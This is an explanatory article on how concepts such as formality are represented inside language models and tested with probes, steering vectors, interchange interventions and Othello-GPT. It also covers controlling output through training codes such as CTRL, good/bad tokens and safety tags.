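# Concept Representations and the Control of Language Model Outputs

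## Concepts inside a model and the two alignment questions they raise

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece and appending it. Users usually want some control over how it writes, such as making it more formal or having it avoid insults. Researchers who study concept representations look for that control in the numbers the model computes between reading its input and producing its output. For example, one quantity among them may rise and fall with the formality of the text. A developer who can find that quantity, or build it into the model, can try raising or lowering it to change how formal the text is.

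Developers already have two common ways to influence a model. In prompting, they change the input, for example by writing "answer formally", and rely on the model to comply. In fine-tuning, they change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on controlling a model by changing its internal quantities. They list several advantages. The approach can work with few examples and adds almost no computation when the model runs. An operator can turn it on or off for each request, adjust its strength, and aim it at a single concept. It also tests whether a quantity represents the intended concept. If changing a supposed formality quantity leaves the text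 as casual as before, the quantity probably represents something else. In the comparisons they tallied, this kind of control tended to outperform prompting and fine-tuning. That result deserves some caution because people who have built a new method have reason to publish favorable comparisons. The survey also lists reliability among the things that still need work.

### From tokens to probabilities

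Before the model computes anything, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector. A vector here is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the mechanism.

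The embedding is the starting value of the hidden state, the vector that a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) holds at each token position. A stack of layers then updates the hidden states. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms what has gathered at each position. Neither overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write out. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update is:

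hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + perceptron output

The last hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added to it. This makes a transformer easy to interfere with, because a person can insert another vector into the sum by addition, just as each layer does.

To get from the last hidden state to a word, the model uses a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the hidden state and the row entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next position. Writing *h* for the hidden state and *w* for a token's row:

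logit(token) = *h* · *w*(token)

Logits can be any size, negative ones included, so the model converts them to probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Only the gaps between logits matter. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves every probability where it was.

During training, an algorithm adjusts all these numbers to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The procedure uses no labels for formality, but a model that kept track of it would predict better, because "Dear Sir or Madam" and "hey guys" have different continuations. This is the usual reason for expecting a model to form concepts that nobody labelled.

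### What counts as a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as something the model computes with, which a person can modify to change the output, paired with a natural-language description of what it represents. "Formal tone" is one of the paper's examples.

Controlling a model's output through a concept requires both a description of the concept and a variable in the model that corresponds to it. A style guide may define formality well, but a developer who has only the guide has no variable to change. If she has a variable but no description of it, she can change the output by adjusting the variable, but she can't say beforehand what she is asking for or tell afterwards whether she got it.

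The missing label would matter less if models reliably divided the world into the same concepts as people do. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing new words to bridge the gap. As a proof of concept, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes repeated responses more varied. The evidence for their assumption is mixed. In a philosophical review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts transfer learning (what a network learned on one task helps with another) as evidence for human-like concepts. He counts adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to make the network err) as evidence against them. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts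 and some non-human ones.

Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. That definition is arguably better for a scientist who wants to know everything a model computes. The pair is more practical for control, because whoever gives the instruction has to name what she wants. But the pair leaves out any nameless quantities that also affect the output, and a developer who changes a named one may disturb those without noticing.

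The model's half of the pair could take several forms. The simplest would be a single entry in one of the model's vectors, called a neuron, that goes up when the text is formal. Freiesleben finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak, because the units often respond only loosely to the concept they supposedly represent and do not play its role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues also report that one neuron can respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions.

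Most work on control therefore looks for a concept direction, an arrow in hidden-state space that may involve many entries of the hidden state. This work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that how far the hidden state extends along the arrow measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the arrow to the hidden state makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cite a fair number of counterexamples.

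### Formal tone, with a label and without one

Formality is a labelled attribute if developers mark it in the training data, and an implicit concept if the model learns it from ordinary text.

Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat (2022), in *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models*, used labels to control formality in translation out of English. In German, for example, "Do you like Legos?" becomes "Magst du Legos?" to a friend and "Mögen Sie Legos?" to a stranger. The researchers gave the model a learned embedding for each of three labels (formal, informal and neutral) and added the chosen one to the output of the encoder, which reads the source sentence. The decoder then wrote the translation from this sum. Some labels came with paired human translations, 400 pairs for German. The researchers labelled further text using grammatical rules or a trained classifier,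 and accepted the classifier's label only when it gave "formal" a probability of at least 0.85 or at most 0.15.

On a small development set, counting only translations where the scorer could identify the form of address, one of their models (mT5-large) used the requested German form every time after training on the human pairs. Another (mBART-large) did so about 96 percent of the time for formal requests and 77 percent for informal ones. The embedding therefore more or less matches its label, but the label covers less than the everyday word "formality" does. The task concerned grammatical formality, such as pronouns and verb forms, so a translation could use "Sie" throughout and still sound casual. The researchers also warn that their rules could bias the training data towards the few grammatical markers the rules encode.

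The implicit route starts from a model that has already been trained. In *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) derived a formality vector for pretrained models from a small number of seed pairs, each containing an informal expression and a formal one. For each pair, they subtracted the model's vector for the informal expression from its vector for the formal one. This should largely cancel what the two expressions share, chiefly their meaning, and averaging the differences over pairs should leave mostly formality. They used the resulting vector to place new texts on a formality scale, not to control a model's output.

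In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for features that respond to slang in several languages, then used them to control a model's output. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 131,072 features. So that vocabulary alone could not separate slang from literal uses, they collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian around words with both senses, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "straight fire". For each language they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on the slang uses, and kept the top hundred. Nine features appeared on all three lists at one layer, and ten at a deeper layer. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was below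 one feature and the largest was seven. Adding the shared features to the model's hidden states shifted the formality of its output in all three languages and in six others not used in the search, including Japanese and Amharic.

Kialy and colleagues did use labels, which another language model assigned to their sentences, but only after Gemma's training and only to locate a representation the model already had. That representation was scattered, with more than 200 features at each layer ranking in the top hundred for only one language. The search found a signal for slang, which is no closer to the German "Sie" than "Sie" is to a well-written letter of condolence, though both projects could fairly call their concept "formality".

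### One direction and two words

A toy example shows how a direction affects the output. Suppose a model has read "I would like to" and its vocabulary has only two words, "purchase" and "buy". The final hidden state is (1, 0) and the formality direction is (0, 1). The output rows are (1, 1) for "purchase" and (1, −0.5) for "buy".

Before any change the logits are:

- purchase: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1
- buy: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 1

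The scores tie, so each word has a probability of 0.50. Now add the formality direction once. The hidden state becomes (1, 1), and the logits become:

- purchase: 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2
- buy: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5

Softmax gives "purchase" a probability of exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(0.5)) = 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or about 0.82. Adding the direction a second time raises it to 0.95, and subtracting the direction once from the original state lowers it to 0.18. Each addition widens the gap between the logits by 1.5, which multiplies the odds on "purchase" by about 4.5.

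The direction affects each word only through that word's row, so it raises "purchase" by 1 and lowers "buy" by 0.5 in every sentence. One could therefore change the rows instead of the hidden state. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) takes this approach. It gives an informal theorem that, under certain assumptions, a shift in style is equivalent to a linear transformation of the output word embeddings (the rows). According to the paper, adding a learned vector to the hidden state has a similar effect.

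Real models are harder to predict than this example. In activation steering, the general name for changing hidden states while a model runs, people often add the vector at a middle layer, and the later layers then compute with the altered state in ways that a simple sum doesn't capture. A real vocabulary also has many thousands of other rows, and even one extra word can cause trouble. Suppose "pursuant" has the row (−1, 2). The first entry is −1 because the word fits the sentence badly, and the second is 2 because it occurs mostly in legal prose and so lies far along the formality direction.

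| Times the direction is added | purchase | buy | pursuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

One addition helps. After three, the likeliest continuation is "I would like to pursuant", which is formal and is not English.

### The two alignment questions

"Alignment" in AI safety usually refers to whether a system as a whole pursues what its developers intend. Here it has a narrower sense, the fit between a human idea and a part of a model, and it comes down to two questions:

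- Does the model contain a structure that matches the concept people mean?
- Does changing that structure change behaviour as intended, and only so?

Freiesleben's account of representation draws on both. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues similarly require a feature to predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Neither definition includes "and only so", the requirement that the intervention change nothing else, which matters a great deal to a developer. The direction in the table easily passes the causal test, but manipulating it also wrecks the sentence.

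A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. Suppose a researcher's formality direction actually tracks business vocabulary. Adding it may make the model write "purchase" every time and pass every test on office email, and nobody will notice the mismatch until someone asks for a letter of condolence. The reverse also happens. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and may not capture everything the model represents about it. More generally, they write, finding an internal mechanism and confirming by experiment that it matters does not automatically give reliable control over the model's behaviour.

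The failures are common enough to matter in practice. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors (concept directions added to hidden states) from seven types of prompt. All seven types shifted behaviour the intended way on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed. Vectors for the same behaviour also often pointed in different directions depending on the prompt type, so it is hard to call any of them *the* direction for that behaviour.

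Steering worked better when the individual training examples gave similar directions, so some of the unreliability probably comes from behaviours that have no single direction. But even when the examples give similar directions, the result may not match the concept people mean. If every formal example in the training set is a business letter, the directions will be very similar, but they may represent business letters rather than formality.

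## How to tell whether a model has a concept and uses it

A developer can't tell from a few good outputs whether her formality direction tracks formality or just business letters. Researchers have built a range of tests for this. The easiest show only that a hidden state contains information about formality. More demanding tests involve changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match, but even these can mislead.

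### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's hidden states. To train one for formality, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled texts through the language model and records the hidden state at one layer for each text. She leaves the language model's own weights alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state *h*:

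score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The probe then turns the score into a probability that the text is formal. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(the probability the probe gave to the correct label). The researcher then measures the loss on texts not used in training.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what a low loss proves. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the label Z before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(Z | h) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The hidden states' information about the label is the difference:

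I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

No probe can have an expected loss below H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label Z that remains given the hidden state h. If half the texts are formal, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the hidden states must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A high loss doesn't prove that the hidden states lack this information, because a better probe might exist.

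Even a low loss may reflect the probe more than the language model. A hidden state usually identifies the word the model has just read, so a flexible probe can memorise a list of formal words and ignore anything else the model computed. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels match no concept in the language model, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes and small perceptrons predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, about equally well. But the perceptrons also predicted the random labels well, so their accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

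A selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still detect these properties, largely because the pretrained word embeddings already contained them. In a synthetic version of the experiment, probes scored well above chance on a property that was pure noise for the task.

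*Use and usability* (2026) argues that if information in one part of a system can't reach the other parts in time and in a form they can use, it plays no role in behaviour and so can't help explain it. Probes can detect such information anyway, and Madsen and colleagues give this weakness as one of their reasons for building concepts into a model during training.

### Taking the information away

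A next step is to delete the information and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the components of the hidden states along the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this, training a new probe on what remained each time, until linear probes did no better than guessing. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced hidden states.

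Deleting part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions far more than deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end hardly hurt them, though an ordinary probe could detect it accurately. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy predicted poorly how much a deletion would hurt.

Later layers might still recover a deleted property from a nonlinear trace that no linear probe detects. The deletion may also remove other information. The comparison with random directions shows that the damage doesn't depend only on how much the researchers removed, but it can't show that they removed only part of speech.

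### Harding's three conditions

Harding turns these worries into a set of conditions, borrowed from the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation has to help explain what a system does. She suggests that a model's hidden states represent a property, relative to some task, if they meet three:

- **Information.** The hidden states carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
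- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to represent the property wrongly.

She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A successful probe shows that the information condition is met. To test for use, a researcher edits a hidden state so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties still predict roughly what they did before. If the model then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

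The requirement about other properties guards against wrongly concluding that a model uses a concept. Harding imagines BERT filling the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This could mean that BERT used the information to choose the verb, but the edit may also have disrupted BERT's analysis of the sentence, so that nothing marks "man" as the subject any more.

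"Plausible" is harder to define. Nobody knows in what form the later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and admits only probes that resemble what the layers could compute. She leaves the exact restriction open. Researchers also can't test every probe and every other property, so in practice they approximate.

Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, one would edit the hidden state until probes classify the word as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the judgement improves. If the hidden state contained no information about parts of speech, that would be a different failure, because there would be no misrepresentation to correct.

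*Representation in large language models* (2025) has an almost identical information condition and a similar condition for use, but it rejects the last condition, misrepresentation, because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, at least in a general account. Even if the paper is right about misrepresentation, the test seems worth keeping for people who want to control a model's outputs, because much of what they hope to do is improve those outputs by repairing faulty states.

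### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible openings. On games with that opening, this copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the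 time.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the hidden states. The best linear probes got about 20 percent of squares wrong. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer got 1.7 percent wrong, compared with 26.2 percent on an untrained copy of the network. Like a control task, this comparison shows that the same probes could not extract the board from just any network that had received the moves.

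The researchers then chose one square partway through a game and adjusted the hidden state until the probe read a different state for that square. They repeated the adjustment at the following layers and let the model finish its prediction. If the model used the board encoded in its hidden state, it should now predict the legal moves on the altered board. The researchers scored 1,000 such cases by counting the legal moves that the model missed and the illegal ones that it included. Relative to the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

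The linear probes had failed because their labels didn't match how the model encodes the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a simple change once someone had thought of it. With those labels, linear probes were about 99 percent accurate in the later layers. The model predicts moves for both sides, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and no single direction for "black" works on both. The researchers could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to the hidden state, with results about as good as before.

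Othello-GPT does well on Harding's conditions. The probes show that its activations carry information about the board, and the linear probes have little capacity to compute the board themselves. The edits are good evidence that the model uses this information. They probably left the other squares intact, because the new predictions fit the whole altered board. The evidence for misrepresentation is more indirect. After an edit, the activations represent a board that differs from the real one, and the model predicts moves that would be legal on the represented board, so it is clearly possible for the activations to represent the board wrongly. Harding's own test would start from one of the model's rare illegal predictions, correct a wrongly represented square, and check whether the prediction improves.

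A game is an unusually easy case, though, because everyone agrees on what the board is and the rules determine exactly which predictions should follow from an edit. Formality has no agreed definition and no comparable rules.

### Interchange interventions

One way to get sharper predictions is to write down a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed testing such a hypothesis by swapping parts of hidden states between inputs. With the German forms of address from the translation work, a test would go like this:

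1. State the hypothesis as a small causal model. Here the addressee determines a variable called formality, and formality and the content together determine the German sentence.
2. Pick the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds formality, for example its extent along one direction.
3. Run two inputs. The base asks a friend "Do you like Legos?" and should give "Magst du Legos?" The source asks a stranger "Would you like tea?" and should give "Möchten Sie Tee?"
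4. Run the base again, but replace the chosen part of its hidden state with the value from the source run.
5. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, which is "Mögen Sie Legos?"

Neither input would normally produce that sentence, so copying the source output would fail the test. If the swapped part held the topic as well as the formality, the output would also mention tea. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the predictions hold for every pair, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network on those inputs.

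This procedure has an advantage over adding a vector of arbitrary length because it inserts a value that the network itself produced. Step 2 is difficult because a concept rarely sits in a few neurons that anyone could pick out by eye. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore trained a rotation of hidden-state space to find new axes along which the swaps would work. The function that connects hidden states to the variables of the hypothesis is called the alignment map. Training this map to make the swaps succeed also makes it easier to accept a false hypothesis.

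### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a hidden state could have two entries. The first is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every text, but raising it would make the output more formal.

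The researcher tests the direction (1, 1), measuring a state's position along it by adding up the state's entries. The informal base is (−1, 0), with a sum of −1, and the formal source is (1, 0), with a sum of 1. To give the base the source's value, she adds (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the output turns formal. Swapping either entry alone would have changed nothing, because the later layers ignore the first entry and the second was 0 in both runs. Swapping along (1, 1) changes the output because the direction combines the first entry, which tracks formality, with the second, which affects the output.

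The researchers found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". They recommend removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and checking whether the effect remains. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that this test counts too many results as illusions. They argue that in a network that spreads concepts over many neurons, directions often include such a part even when the explanation is good.

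Both sides can be right about different uses. A developer who only wants formal text may not care which pathway produces it. If she also wants to monitor the model, the pathway matters, because activation along the dormant part of the direction will stay at zero even when the model writes formally.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a broader objection. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. This is possible because, if each input produces a distinct hidden state, a flexible enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and encode the result as a hidden state that produces the right output. Using such maps, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task in randomly initialised language models, which could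 not do the task.

The usual reply is to restrict the map before the test, for instance to rotations, because a rotation can't carry out the algorithm itself. This assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, and if that is wrong, a real concept may fail the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, instead appeal to generalization and prediction. An alignment fitted to one set of sentences should also predict the effect of swaps on new ones. Even with either reply, a high accuracy score means little until the reader knows how flexible the map was and how an untrained network scores with the same kind of map.

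### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that doesn't require training the map. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the hidden state at each layer would affect the final hidden states at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts and combined the average with the model's output table. The resulting "Jacobian lens" gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say that token at some point.

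The researchers used these directions to look for steps that a model takes without writing them down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal state in the middle layers had a large component along the direction for "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped only the state's coordinates for "spider" and "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swapping the unstated concept with a random alternative from the same category produced the alternative's answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

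Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the "ant" direction just contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

In another experiment, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the lens directions. So most of what a probe picks up may have little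 effect on the answer.

Outside support is decent but incomplete. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited commentaries, includes an attempt by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Some experiments replicated, including the multilingual ones, but the poetry and arithmetic ones did not. Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes or a weaker model. In the experiments on two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that already lie close together. He still finds the central claim convincing, and expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

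The most useful result on whether a model uses a concept shows that it can represent one without using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, yet across eight passages the swap changed the model's answers to questions and left its continuations largely unchanged.

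In other tests, the model chose next words that fitted the tense or register of a passage, but the lens showed the name of that property only when someone asked about it. A developer who edits the lens direction for "formal" might change what a model says about a letter's tone without changing the tone of the letters it writes.

The evidence for Harding's information condition is good wherever the lens gives a clear reading. The researchers concede that they cannot interpret some readings and that the lens can name only single-token concepts. The use condition holds for some tasks and fails for others, which supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. Sutter's objection applies less to the swaps than it would to a trained map, since the lens is linear and nobody fitted it to make the swaps succeed. Leaving the rest of the hidden state untouched doesn't guarantee that every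 other property stays readable, but the fluent Spanish suggests that the swaps damaged little else.

As with Othello-GPT, the swaps show that a false state can produce a matching false answer. But the swaps insert the errors, and Harding's test for misrepresentation requires an error that the model made by itself and that an edit can correct.

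## Attribute codes learned from labelled text

The previous section described tests for finding a concept in a trained model. A developer who controls the training can instead put a concept into the model by placing a label before each training text and training the model on both. Researchers call this conditional training. The label becomes a control code, a token the developer can supply later to request text with the labelled attribute.

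The researcher created the variable and knows its name, so she doesn't need a probe to find it. She still has to check whether it matches what people mean by that name, and how reliably the text changes with it.

### How a label becomes a control

In conditional training the model predicts each token from a code *c* as well as from the tokens before it, so for a text *x* of *n* tokens it learns:

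p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Suppose the training data consists of business letters that start with the token "formal" and chat messages that start with "informal". Each of these codes has an embedding, like any other token, and attention can carry information from the code's position to every later one. The embeddings start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. For example, if the model gives too little probability to "Dear" after "formal", the training algorithm slightly changes the embedding of "formal" to raise that probability. After enough letters and messages, the two embeddings differ in whatever ways help predict the text.

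A code helps most at the start of a text. After "Dear Sir or Madam", the words already show that the letter is formal, so the code adds little. Training therefore strongly rewards using the code for the first few words and rewards it less after that.

To get a formal letter, the developer gives the model the code "formal" and lets it continue. This is a kind of prompting, but the code's effect comes entirely from the labelled data.

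### CTRL and its codes

Researchers were conditioning text on explicit attributes before modern language models existed, as Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Steerable by Design*. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this at scale in *CTRL*, with a 1.63-billion-parameter model that they described as the largest language model publicly released at the time.

Researchers at Salesforce trained the language model CTRL on 140 gigabytes of text. This was too much to label by hand, so they based each text's code on its source. Project Gutenberg texts got the code "Books", Amazon reviews got "Reviews", and posts from 45 Reddit forums got codes such as "Horror" and "Legal". The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code at the start of every sequence, so a long book repeated its code throughout. Reviews could also have a second code for their star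 rating, and web pages had one for their address.

These codes changed the text considerably. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene of screaming under "Horror", while under "Reviews" it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and gave it four stars. Made-up web addresses also worked as codes. The researchers wrote a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The evidence for control consists of examples like these, so it doesn't show how often a code fails.

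The codes also work in reverse. Since the model gives p(x | c) for every code, Bayes' rule ranks the sources most likely to contain a given text:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

With equal prior probabilities for all codes, the model scored "Global warming is a lie." as most typical of a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop, the same sentence was most typical of a forum for simple explanations. Contradictory claims often had the same likely sources, because people argue about them in the same places. Keskar and colleagues therefore warn that the model learns only correlations between sources and cultural associations, not which claims are true.

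### Good and bad tokens

The codes in CTRL describe where a text came from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used codes for whether people would want the text at all. An automatic scorer, or reward function *R*, rated every segment of the training data, and a threshold *t* turned the rating into one of two tokens:

code = "good" if R(segment) ≥ t, otherwise "bad"

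Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments (sentences, or lines in program code) worked much better than labelling whole documents. They left about 1 percent of segments unlabelled, which slightly helped the model with ordinary text. The model still learned from the bad segments, but when generating text it started from the label "good".

They tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Scorer | What earned a "good" token |
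|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | A classifier of toxic comments | A toxicity probability of about 0.0006 or less |
| Avoiding personal information | A detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and the like | No detections |
| Following PEP8, the Python style guide | A style checker | No violations |

For each task they trained models from scratch with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They compared conditional training with standard training and four other ways of using the same scores:

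- **Filtering** drops documents with a low average score and trains repeatedly on the rest.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring segments.
- **Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each segment's influence on training by exp(R/β), where β sets how much the score matters.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** uses the gap between the actual score and a predicted one instead of the score itself.

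Conditional training performed best overall. Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Only conditional training achieved one of the best available trade-offs between score and ability on all three tasks. Filtering scored better on Python style, but lost considerable ability on that task and on personal information. Unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity, and the two regression methods lost ability while barely improving scores over standard training.

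The conditionally trained models roughly matched the standard ones on language benchmarks, but they were worse at writing working programs and produced less varied samples.

Introducing the codes earlier in training also helped. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when the researchers began with standard training and added the codes for the second half of the data, and 0.0023 when they added them for only the last tenth.

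These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the same scorers labelled the training data and graded the samples. If the toxicity classifier misses a kind of insult, those insults get "good" tokens in training and good scores in the test.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were tiny even for 2023, and its recommendation to bring human preferences into pretraining has not become the usual practice. Castillo and colleagues point out that developers still mostly pretrain on plain text and align the model afterwards. But Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data, and later researchers developed the idea further in work on safety and training efficiency.

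### A warning tag inside the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a single tag to mark potentially unsafe content. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Korbak's. They rated the training text for safety with two classifiers and used the more severe rating. They then inserted copies of the tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5 percent of its length, and put none in safe text.

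A model trained this way learns p(tag | text so far) and can estimate whether the passage it is writing is the kind that contains warnings. The researchers use this estimate in a decoding method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by a token, and retains the most probable ones. The safe version adds a step:

1. Extend each candidate with its likeliest next tokens.
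2. For each result, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable texts and repeat.

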